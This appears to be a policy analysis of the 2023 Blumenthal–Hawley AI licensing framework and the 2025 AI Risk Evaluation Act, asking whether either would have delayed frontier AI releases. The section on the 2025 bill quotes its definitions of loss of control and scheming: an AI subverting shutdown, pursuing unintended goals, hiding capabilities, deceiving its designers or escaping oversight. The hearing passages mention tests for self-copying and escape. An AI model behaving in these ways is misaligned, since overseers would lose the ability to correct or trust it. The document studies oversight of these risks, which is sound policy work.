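# The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley AI Framework and the 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act: Would Either Have Delayed Frontier AI?

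## What are the two proposals, and what would count as a delay?

The Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act (2023) and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 are proposals by US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for federal oversight of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. The 2023 framework, a one-page statement of principles, proposed that companies should need a license to develop such models. The 2025 bill would require developers to take part in a government testing program before releasing their largest models. Neither is law, so a delay here means that a company would have trained or released a frontier model later than it did if Congress had enacted either plan.

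Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Hawley, a Missouri Republican, are both former attorneys general of their states. When they published the framework, Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Their partnership matters because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so bipartisan support is a crucial first step, as Solender (2026) notes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

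The senators announced their framework on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The framework, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, has five headings: licensing under an independent oversight body, legal liability for harms, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. Licensing bears most directly on delay. The framework sets no deadlines and no numerical threshold for which models count, giving only OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example. At a hearing the following week, Blumenthal called it a "blueprint", invited criticism and hoped for legislation by the end of the year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. A law based on the framework could have been strict or mild, so any estimate of its effect depends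 on assumptions about the missing details.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, is a full legislative text. Hawley introduced it with Blumenthal on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and fine developers who release a covered model without taking part. The senators presented it as a way to gather evidence. In his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley said the testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". The bill's stated purposes do not include slowing AI down. Solender reported that in September 2026 the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

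### Where in a model's life a rule can act

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The training run is the computation that sets the weights. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications. The 2025 bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold. A data center with 100,000 such chips would take just under twelve days at full speed, but real runs take longer because they fall well short of full speed.

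Development begins with planning, when the company chooses a design and size for the model, gathers data and secures chips. It then carries out the training run, which produces a raw model. Next, the company trains the model further on much smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and declines some requests, and tests what the model can do and how it behaves. At some point the developer's own staff begin using the model in their work, which is called internal use. The last stage is release, when the developer gives people outside the company access to the model.

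In practice these stages overlap, and outsiders often learn how long each one took only afterwards, if at all. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the dates. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced the model 42 days later, on April 7. For GPT-5, the only firm figure is that an outside evaluator had access for three weeks before release. OpenAI's own internal use may have lasted longer. Delaney and colleagues think the internal-only period has shortened since GPT-4, though they acknowledge that its exact length is often unknown.

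A rule can apply at any of these stages. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal modeled on aircraft certification, would apply at nearly all of them. A developer would need authorization before training any model above a size threshold. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before allowing release under stated conditions.

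Most licensing in other risky industries applies when a product reaches the public. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) explains why that may be too late for AI, because a thief can steal the weights or an insider can leak them before release, and some developers may never release a model, instead using it in-house and selling what it produces. The 2025 bill's prohibition nevertheless applies at release, when a developer would "deploy" a system, meaning provide access to it outside the developer's custody. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, welcomed the bill but considered this a missed opportunity. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) notes that developers would not have to disclose anything before they begin training a model or use it internally.

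Newer proposals also differ on this point. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a House discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release.

### Registration, licenses, approval and evaluation

Rules also differ in what the government decides. Under a registration rule, the company reports who it is and what it is building, and the government decides nothing, so the only wait is the time it takes to file.

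A regulator decides whether to grant a company license by reviewing the company, its procedures and perhaps its record. A licensed company can then train or release one model after another, as long as it keeps to the license's conditions. The wait comes mostly at the start, and it could be long if every developer applies to a new office in the same month. After that, the license might not delay a particular model at all, unless one of the conditions is slow to meet.

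Model-by-model approval adds a wait to every product cycle. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The familiar example is new drugs in the United States. The 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and amendments in 1962 extended that to 180 days. A regulator can also refuse approval, in which case the product has no release date until the company changes it or the regulator reverses its decision.

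On paper, evaluation without the power to block a release is the second mildest of the four, after registration. Government testers examine the model and write a report. A bad report may embarrass the company into fixing the model or persuade Congress to act, but it does not by itself keep the model off the market. However, a law can make taking part in the evaluation a condition of release, as the 2025 bill does. The evaluators still cannot fail a model, but the developer may not release it without having done its part. How long this could delay a release depends on what taking part requires and when it is complete.

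Writers on the two proposals often confuse these kinds of rule. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the 2025 bill would bar a model from the market until it met required safety criteria. The bill contains no such criteria. It requires developers to participate in its program and, on request, to provide materials such as code and weights. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) was more accurate in reporting that developers could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements. Similarly, *Certified Safe* cites the 2023 framework as an example of support for approval regulation, although Blumenthal described it at the time as a licensing regime for companies. The senators' own wording added to the confusion, because they wrote of companies registering with the oversight body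 in one sentence and of licensing requirements in the next.

These distinctions affect how many models could be delayed. A company license could delay a developer's first covered training run without affecting its next five models, while a requirement to approve each model could delay all six.

### Measuring added delay

A 30-day review does not necessarily delay anything by 30 days. Added delay is the time between the date on which the company would have acted anyway and the date on which the rule allows it to act. For a release, let P be the date on which the company would have released the model with no rule in place, and R the date on which the review ends. Then:

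added delay = max(0, R − P)

The "max" keeps the result from falling below zero, because a review that finishes early does not make a company release a model before it wants to.

Suppose the review takes 30 days. If it starts 40 days before the planned release, it causes no delay. If it starts only 10 days before, the company must wait another 20 days. For a review of a given length, the delay depends on how early the developer hands the model over, which depends partly on whether the reviewers will accept an unfinished version. If they insist on the final version, or start again whenever the developer changes something, little of the review can overlap with the company's own testing.

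The same formula works for training, with P as the date the company would have started the run and R as the date it gets its license or authorization. It doesn't work for an outright refusal, because then there is no R. A refusal is a ban on the model, and it makes little sense to average it with waits of a few weeks.

P is the weak point in any such calculation. Companies seldom publish their planned dates, and plans slip for reasons that have nothing to do with the government. A company that expects a review may also plan around it by submitting earlier or setting a later release date from the outset. If it sets a later date, the measured delay is zero even though the review did delay the release. OpenAI was unusual in stating its plan for GPT-5.6 openly. It had intended an open launch but began with a limited preview at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress.

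GPT-5.6 also shows that the length of a delay depends on which release is measured. The wider public had to wait, but a small group of trusted partners got access on the planned launch day, so their delay was zero. Under the 2025 bill's definition, even that preview would count as deployment because it gave people outside the company access. The difference between P and R measures a delay only if both refer to the same kind of release.

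### Why a late release need not mean late capability

A model has its capabilities once training is finished, whether or not the public has access. If a rule applies only at release, the developer's staff can keep using the model during the review, and the company can begin training the next one. Such a rule might add 20 days of delay to the release and none to the next training run.

This matters more as AI does more of the work of AI research. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, write that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate research and development, with limited outside oversight. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal use as "upstream" of release, because a company that uses its best systems to speed up research is already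 determining which products will exist later, and when. If so, a delay at release would come after the work that sets the pace of development.

Release dates may affect capability. Sales help to pay for the next training run, and users find faults and uses that the developer's own testers missed. Rival companies and outside researchers also learn from a released model, and a delay would make them wait. A few weeks' delay would probably make little difference, but a year's delay could make a good deal. A delay could also help capability research by leaving it chips that would otherwise be serving customers. The net effect is uncertain and may differ from one company to another.

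Companies also hold models back when no rule requires them to. Delaney and colleagues expect that developers may become more reluctant to release models that substantially speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners and had no plan for general sale, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Since no general launch was planned, a release review could hardly have delayed one.

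A delay to training is different because it also delays every later stage. If a company starts the training run 30 days late, it will tend to finish the model, use it internally and release it 30 days late too. It could make up some of that time by shortening its own testing, but that would work against the rule's aim of making models safer.

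## What would the 2023 framework have required of AI developers?

Only the 2023 framework's five-sentence paragraph on licensing could have delayed a frontier model. It would have required some AI companies to register with a federal oversight body and run four kinds of safety program as a condition of their license. Blumenthal and Hawley did not specify whether the license would permit a company to develop advanced AI at all, release one particular model, or start one particular training run. A company would have waited once for a general license, but repeatedly if it needed one for each model or training run.

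### The licensing paragraph

The framework's licensing paragraph, as Senator Blumenthal's office published it, covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. General-purpose models are covered because of what they can do and high-risk models because of how people use them, so a small face-matching program for police departments might have needed a license even if it cost almost nothing to train. A bank or hospital that only bought access to someone else's model would not have had to register, because the paragraph applies to developers.

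To hold a license, a company would have had to give the oversight body information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The senators did not define these terms, but all four are common in other regulated industries. Risk management is a standing procedure for identifying what could go wrong and deciding how to respond. Pre-deployment testing happens before release, and data governance covers how a company collects, checks and protects its data. Incident reporting means telling the authorities when a system fails or hurts someone.

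Blumenthal had explained his interest in two of these programs at a subcommittee hearing on July 25, 2023. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he pointed out that AI companies, unlike airlines, had no duty to report an alarming fault they discovered and nowhere to report it. All three witnesses favored a reporting rule. On testing, he contrasted Anthropic, which had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons, with an unnamed company that had apparently given the same work to graduate students. He asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise but cared more about being able to change the rules as people learned which tests worked.

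The framework contains no such qualifications. Both companies in Blumenthal's example could have said they maintained a testing program, although one program took months and the other may have been much quicker. The time a licensed company had to spend on testing would have depended on rules that nobody had written.

The oversight body could also audit "companies seeking licenses", which suggests a check at the time of application. The senators did not say how long an audit could last or whether the body would repeat it. They wanted the body to cooperate with other enforcers, and they raised the possibility of giving state attorneys general "concurrent enforcement authority", meaning the power to enforce the same rules. A state could then have brought a case against a developer that was in good standing with the federal body.

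The oversight body would report on technical developments and the economic effects of AI, including effects on jobs. Its staff would work under strong conflict-of-interest rules to limit "capture and revolving door concerns". Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The revolving door is the movement of staff between regulators and companies, which can give an official a reason to please a future employer.

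The framework's other four parts have less to do with timing. Private citizens and the oversight body could have sued AI companies over privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms. Congress would have made clear that Section 230, which protects online platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts, does not cover AI. Export controls and sanctions would have kept advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would have had to disclose essential facts about their models' training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and the oversight body would have kept a public database of models and incidents. People would have had the right to know when AI was making decisions about them, the right to ask for human review, and more control over their personal data. The senators also wanted strict limits on generative AI for children.

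### What the witnesses wanted from a license

Licensing had come up at the subcommittee's first AI hearing of the year, on May 16, 2023. According to the transcript, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He also wanted audits by outside experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as a check on whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

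Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computation used in training, though he preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He did not think the models of 2023 needed a licensing agency, but he told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted one for the much more powerful systems that might follow. Blumenthal and Hawley went further in September, when they gave GPT-4, which was already on sale, as an example of a model that would need a license.

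The other two witnesses in May disagreed about whether AI needed a new agency. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a product reached about 100 million people, and an agency that could withdraw products afterwards. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she conceded that some AI tools might need a license. Graham and Senator Peter Welch both compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a license.

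Hawley was the most skeptical of the senators about having an agency regulate AI. He said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and suggested that Congress let people sue AI companies instead. By September he had endorsed both an agency and lawsuits.

Hawley also asked the witnesses about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, but he thought the letter framed the issue wrongly. He wanted the focus to be on "safety standards that a model needs to pass before training". Blumenthal worried that foreign rivals would continue during a pause and spoke against "a flat stop sign". He was therefore not proposing a license to halt development, although a licensing scheme can cause unintended delays.

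At the July hearing, Blumenthal said the country needed some kind of regulatory agency, and he listed licensing among the areas where he saw a bipartisan consensus forming. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, called for licenses for "people and organizations", with standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing and an agency but put more emphasis on recalls. Under his proposal, if a system broke a rule, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons, its developer would have to take it off the market until the developer could show that this would never happen again.

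Amodei cared more about whether each new model had passed "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release than about who held a license. He wanted outside testers and government security experts to run some of those tests. He had no preference between creating a new agency and giving existing ones more powers, as long as it happened fast. He expected that within two or three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon, and he wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026. He also warned that the science of testing was at an early stage, and that a regulator's approval would be "a rubber stamp" if nobody could measure the risks.

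The senators had published their framework by the third hearing, on September 12. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), records Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, calling the framework a very strong and positive step. He endorsed licenses for advanced models and for high-risk uses. He compared them to a driver's license and described them as a "gate" that a company must pass before it offers a model or an application to anyone. The comparison is a little confused, because a driver's license covers many different cars and so resembles a license for a company, whereas Smith's gate seems to apply to each model.

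William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, was more guarded. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing "when necessary", with lighter rules elsewhere. He considered uncontrollable general AI to be science fiction and did not ask for a license to develop frontier models. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought audits, assessments and certifications were necessary but only "half measures", which companies turn into box-checking exercises. He wanted outright bans on some uses, such as emotion recognition, and legal duties of loyalty and care. His criticism applies to much of the licensing paragraph, since all four of its conditions are procedures for a company to maintain rather than limits on what its models may do.

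### Company license, model approval or training permission?

The wording fits a company license best. "Companies" must register, and the body may audit "companies seeking licenses". Developers maintain the four programs, and a program can continue from one model to the next. At the September hearing, Blumenthal described the proposal as licensing for "companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development". The law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients in *Oversight of AI* (2023) that companies would have to register and pursue a license. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policy documents, also describes a licensing regime for developers. On this reading, OpenAI would have completed one full application and then kept the body informed about each new model.

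The case for reading the framework as requiring model-by-model approval rests on its requirements to register "information about AI models" and to test models before deployment. A body that receives the details of every model and can insist on testing has much of what it needs to judge models one at a time. The Center for AI Policy, a group that advocated AI safety legislation, read the framework this way. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) praised the senators for proposing licenses for "advanced general-purpose AI models like GPT-4". It also suggested a fast-track form for approving models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection or demand forecasting.

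However, a company that registers information about a model has not necessarily asked for permission to release it. The framework makes developers responsible for testing, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether the results are good enough. The Center for AI Policy filled this gap with its own suggestion that the licensing body examine how developers engineer models to be safer, protect them against theft and leaks, and test them for dangerous abilities such as designing biological weapons or deceiving people. These suggestions were sensible, but they reflect the group's hopes more than the senators' proposal.

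The reading that developers would have needed permission for each training run has the least support. The best argument for it is the word "developing", since a company develops a model long before release and training is central to that work. The Center for AI Policy wrote that companies would have to apply for and receive a license when developing such models, which could mean before training. Altman's remark about standards to pass before training and the senators' comparison with building a nuclear plant also support this reading. But the licensing paragraph does not mention training or computing power, and deployment is the only stage in a model's life that it names.

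But even a company license could have delayed a developer's first covered training run if the law barred companies from developing a sophisticated model without one.

Specialists at the time did not always separate these possibilities. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) discussed what the government would need to do to "license firms". In the same passage, it quoted its executive director, who had told a House committee that a new agency might be needed to "license AI software". A law would have had to choose one or require both.

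### What a bill would have had to add

The most obvious gap is the lack of a threshold for "sophisticated," which could mean as capable as GPT-4, trained with as much computation as GPT-4, or close to the best model of the day. A threshold fixed at GPT-4's ability would cover more developers every year as training became cheaper, while one that moved with the frontier might only ever cover a few companies. The Center for AI Policy wanted numerical thresholds that the oversight body would adjust over time, because better algorithms can produce the same ability with less computation. Altman had made the same point about computation in May.

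The framework also set no deadline for the body to answer an application, and the senators did not say whether a company could go ahead if it heard nothing. American drug law, by contrast, began with a 60-day limit on the regulator. Without such a limit, nobody can work out from the framework's text how long a delay would have lasted.

The senators also did not say on what grounds the licensing body could refuse a license. If it could refuse only because one of the four programs was missing, a large company could probably have fixed this within weeks by hiring staff and writing procedures. If it could refuse because a model was too dangerous, the company might have waited indefinitely. CSET argued that the government would first have to define the elements of safety, responsibility and harm it wanted companies to address before release. It offered its work on the AI Incident Database, a collection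 of cases in which AI systems caused harm, as a starting point.

The witnesses had suggested different standards. Marcus wanted developers to make a "safety case", an argument to qualified outside reviewers that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. Altman wanted developers to pass a list of specific tests. A list would probably be quicker to apply, but it would miss any danger that nobody had thought to test for. Amodei said developers could not easily detect every bad behavior before releasing a system widely.

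The framework names no penalty for developing a model without a license. Its liability section deals instead with companies whose systems cause harm. Graham and Altman had agreed in May that an agency should be able to take a license away, but the framework does not include this power either. The licensing body would also have needed some way to find unlicensed developers. The Center for AI Policy proposed requiring anyone who sold or transferred the most powerful AI chips to report it, so that the government would know who could train a large model.

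Finally, the senators did not say what would happen to companies that already had models on the market. GPT-4 had been out for about six months when they published the framework. A law could have made OpenAI withdraw it until it got a license, let the company keep offering it while its application was pending, or exempted older models. The choice would have greatly affected delay in the first year, when every major developer would have been applying at once. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, which could have settled the question, but no licensing bill followed.

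### Objections and replies in 2023

Some critics doubted that AI needed its own regulator. Lina Khan, then the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and others argued that existing agencies had the competence and experience to regulate it, according to Mintz's *Leader Schumer Holds Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023). Montgomery had told the senators much the same in May, and added that waiting for a new agency could delay action on existing harms. Senator Chris Coons replied that the existing agencies lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need, and Montgomery agreed. Blumenthal answered in September that laws on airline and drug safety had never removed the need for separate rules on cars and medical devices. Smith thought the country needed both an AI agency and the existing ones. He did not want an AI agency to take over drug approvals from the Food and Drug Administration,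 for example, but he thought every agency would have to learn how to assess AI.

One worry about large companies was that they would capture the regulator, as Hawley had warned in May. Blumenthal largely shared this concern. He said that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures, and that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientific expertise. Russell estimated in July that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups pursuing human-level AI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and said that no agency could match it. To guard against capture, the framework included conflict-of-interest rules and a right for private citizens to sue, which Blumenthal described as a good check on a captive agency.

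The other worry was that the rules would protect large companies even if the regulator was honest. Marcus warned that a heavy burden could "keep out the little players", because only big companies could afford to comply. Altman said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, with lighter rules for smaller start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. OpenAI could easily afford a license, so this position suited it, but a high threshold for requiring a license would have largely answered the objection. The framework did not set one, and its separate category for high-risk uses could have brought in many small companies. Its conflict-of-interest rules and provision for private lawsuits would not have made a license cheaper.

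Open models raised a harder problem because their developers publish the weights, so outsiders can run the models or train them further. Another law firm, Kilpatrick, observed in *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI (Sens. Blumenthal and Hawley) and Senate Hearing* that such models complicated the question of federal licensing. Dally told the senators that AI algorithms and tools were already available worldwide and that no company or nation controlled a "chokepoint". If he was right, a strict American license might have burdened the companies that obeyed it without stopping anyone else.

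Bengio, who described himself as a lifelong advocate of open source, took the opposite view about the largest models. Training one cost around $100 million, he said, but adapting a published one to a harmful purpose was very cheap. Few companies could produce such models, so the government could prevent further releases of their weights. Amodei similarly thought that small and medium-sized open models were useful and that the risks of those released so far were fairly limited, but he was very concerned about the larger ones that would follow.

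The framework does not mention open models, although Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta about LLaMA, which leaked after a limited release. It is unclear whether a university group that downloaded a model and trained it further would have been "developing" it and so needed its own license. It is also unclear how Meta could have met license conditions for a model running on other people's machines, where the company could not monitor incidents or withdraw the model.

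## What would the 2025 bill require of AI developers?

The 2025 bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to participate in a Department of Energy testing program and to give the Department the materials it requests, including model weights. A developer that did not do both could not release its system. On the most natural reading, release depends on the developer's cooperation and not on the test results, so a model could fail every test and still be released. But the bill does not define "participate", and the Department could argue that a developer has not fully participated until the tests are finished. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing them, so on that reading a release could be delayed indefinitely.

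### Which systems and developers the bill covers

The 2023 framework covered "sophisticated" models without defining the word. The 2025 bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one that was trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable or dangerous it turns out to be. A company can estimate that figure before it starts training. However, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that some high-risk systems could fall below the threshold as algorithms improve.

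The bill also leaves unclear which operations count. Developers usually train a model in stages. If the main run takes 9 × 10^25 operations and later training takes another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the bill covers the model only if both stages count. Some developers also use one model to write training examples for another, and the computation used to write them may or may not count. The bill's definition of "computing power" doesn't resolve this, because it includes the resources used to deploy and run AI as well as those used to train it.

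The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of a covered system by rule, but the rule would have no effect until Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Biometric Update describes this as a way to keep the threshold in line with reality, but it would be slow, because a joint resolution must pass both houses and go to the president, like an ordinary bill. The Center for AI Policy had wanted the 2023 oversight body to adjust its own thresholds over time, but the 2025 bill does not give the Department of Energy that power.

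The bill defines a covered developer as a person, which in law includes a company, that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. This partly answers a question the framework left open about people who download a published model and train it further. They are developers too if the original model is above the threshold and their changes are substantial, but the bill does not define "substantially". A start-up that retrained a large open model might have to join the program even though it had never seen the original training data and could not hand it over.

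### What counts as a release

The bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", and expressly includes open-source releases. The definition is less clear about the usual way of selling a frontier model, in which customers use it over the internet while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Those customers get access from outside the company, but the model arguably never leaves the developer's custody.

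If deployment depends on custody of the model, launching a hosted chatbot would not count as deployment. The ban would apply to little besides published weights and copies sold to customers, so several of the largest American developers could mostly ignore it. One argument for this reading is that people normally have custody of a thing, not of access to it. Another is that courts tend to interpret an unclear law narrowly when it punishes people.

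The broader reading, under which any access for outsiders counts, is more likely to be right. The words "otherwise provide access" would have almost no purpose if the ban applied only when a developer handed over a copy. The bill's supporters and critics have also both assumed that it covers commercial launches. A drafter could remove the doubt by adding a few words about remote access.

The broader reading has some odd results. Outside evaluators often get access to a model before its launch, as one did with GPT-5, and this would count as deployment because the access is outside the developer's custody. So would giving the weights to the Department. The ban applies only to deployment "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which presumably excludes giving a model to the government for testing. A developer that hired a private testing company in another state would have a weaker argument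 that the ban didn't apply, and might have to join the federal program before giving that company access.

The ban is also limited to covered developers. It begins with "no person may deploy", but only a covered developer can "deploy" under the definition. A cloud company that resold access to a model would therefore fall outside the ban unless it owned the model or had substantially modified it.

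### The duty to participate, the ban and the fine

Section 4 has two duties. Each covered developer must participate in the program, and it must provide, on request, the materials and information "necessary to carry out the program". These may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the weights
- the "interface engine", which appears to mean the software through which people use the system
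- details of its training and design

The Department does not have to request everything on this list. It could decide that testers need only a connection to the model, and not request the weights. But the bill sets no deadline for developers to respond and no procedure for disputing a request. A late request for a full copy of the training data could delay a launch even if the testers were otherwise satisfied, because the files may be enormous and some may belong to other companies.

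Section 4(b) prohibits anyone from deploying a covered system unless "that person is in compliance with subsection (a)", which contains the two duties. This condition applies to the developer rather than to each model, so in this respect the bill resembles a company license more than model-by-model approval. A developer that complies might be able to release a new model without separate clearance for it. One that refused to hand over the weights of an old model might be unable to release a new one.

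Anyone who violates the duties or the ban faces a fine of at least $1 million per day, with no upper limit. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the fine applies for each day a developer does not submit the required information, while Nextgov reported that it applies for each day the system operates "without government clearance". MeriTalk's account is closer to the text, which has no clearance procedure, although releasing a model while out of compliance is also a violation. The bill does not specify who would impose the fine, whether it would be civil or criminal, or whether a developer that violated both the duties and the ban would pay twice.

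The fine applies to the duties as well as the ban, so a developer could owe it without releasing anything. This qualifies MIRI's criticism that the bill misses training and internal use. Once a model had passed the threshold, the Department could ask about it even if only the developer's staff were using it. But the Department would first have to know that the model existed, and no provision requires a developer to announce one. A company might also argue that an in-house model is not for use in commerce, though that would be hard to maintain if the model helped build products for sale.

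### What the Department would have to do

The Secretary of Energy would have to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. Its testers would collect data on how likely each system is to cause or attempt an "adverse AI incident". This term covers loss of control, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure, the risk that an adversary will weaponize the system, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. It is hard to see how testers could measure damage to the labor market by examining one unreleased model.

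The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very broad. It includes a system that subverts a shutdown mechanism or pursues goals its designers did not intend. It also includes one that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which could describe a chatbot that answers in English after its operator has told it to use French. The last item on the list is a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The earlier items don't explicitly require serious harm, though a lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise" implies they do.

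Scheming means deceiving the people who design or operate a system, for example by hiding its true capabilities. It also includes attempts to escape oversight, so the same behavior can count as both scheming and loss of control. The bill does not require a model to be free of these behaviors before release, so the broad definitions would not directly block a launch. They would give testers more to look for, which could delay release if developers had to wait for testing to finish.

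The testing methods would have to be at least as strong as the "jailbreaking" techniques (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) that testers expect outside the laboratory. Red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses) would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated criminals or spies. Some of the testing would be classified. Where feasible, the Department would also arrange independent third-party assessments. Each participating developer would then get a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the testers had identified. The Department would also develop "recommended" containment protocols and mitigation strategies, which developers would not have to adopt.

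The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. If the program opened on the last day allowed, that would leave 270 days to test models and draw conclusions. The plan would have to contain an analysis of the test results, including signs that systems can copy themselves or automate AI development. It would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously, and include suggestions on whether oversight needs a new agency or more money. The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year.

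The plan must also "recommend" standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. MIRI wrote that the recommendations "can include" licensing, but the bill says they must. A Secretary who disliked licensing could probably comply by recommending a very light version, and Congress could ignore the advice. Still, licensing, the central idea of the 2023 framework, remains in the bill as a possible next step. The Free State Foundation's *Sanders' AI Bill Is a Red Herring and Blackburn's Has Problems* (2026) objects to similar provisions in a later draft and describes them as directing the Department to develop licensing requirements. That overstates them a little, since the Department could only propose a licensing system to Congress, not put one into effect.

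The program would develop "proposed options" for oversight, "including potential nationalization" (government ownership), for use if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially alter itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* incorrectly said that the Department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology" if it judged adverse events probable enough. The clause only directs officials to write options, and Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could act on them. A few months earlier, Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) had correctly described the clause as a duty to recommend measures.

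### Does a model have to pass?

Many press accounts described the bill as if a model had to meet a safety standard. Nextgov referred to safety criteria, and PYMNTS's *Senators to Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025) reported that developers could not deploy models until they met the program's criteria. Reason wrote of "testing and approval before deployment". FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that systems would be "sidelined" until the developer showed that its product complied with the program.

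Part of the confusion may come from the senators' own summary. Axios, which saw a memo about the bill before its introduction, wrote of the program's "requirements", and PYMNTS called them criteria in a story based on the Axios report. But a requirement can simply be to take part and supply the documents. Senator Hawley's office described the duty as submitting product information to the Department before deploying new technology.

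The bill's text supports this milder description. Section 4(b) refers only to compliance with the two duties, and neither duty mentions a result. No provision lets the Secretary refuse a release or defines an acceptable level of risk. The program would "offer" testing, which is a mild verb. It would be strange for Congress to create an approval system in section 4 and then ask in section 5 for advice on whether and how to create one.

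The Department could instead reason that a developer has not participated in an evaluation until the evaluation has taken place. The duty to participate is separate from the duty to supply materials, so it presumably involves more than sending files. Testing is the program's main activity, and "participating entities" are to receive a report based on its outcomes. Hawley's statement that the bill would "guarantee common-sense testing" also supports this reading. If a company could launch a system the same day it enrolled, the testers might learn about a danger only after millions of people had access to it.

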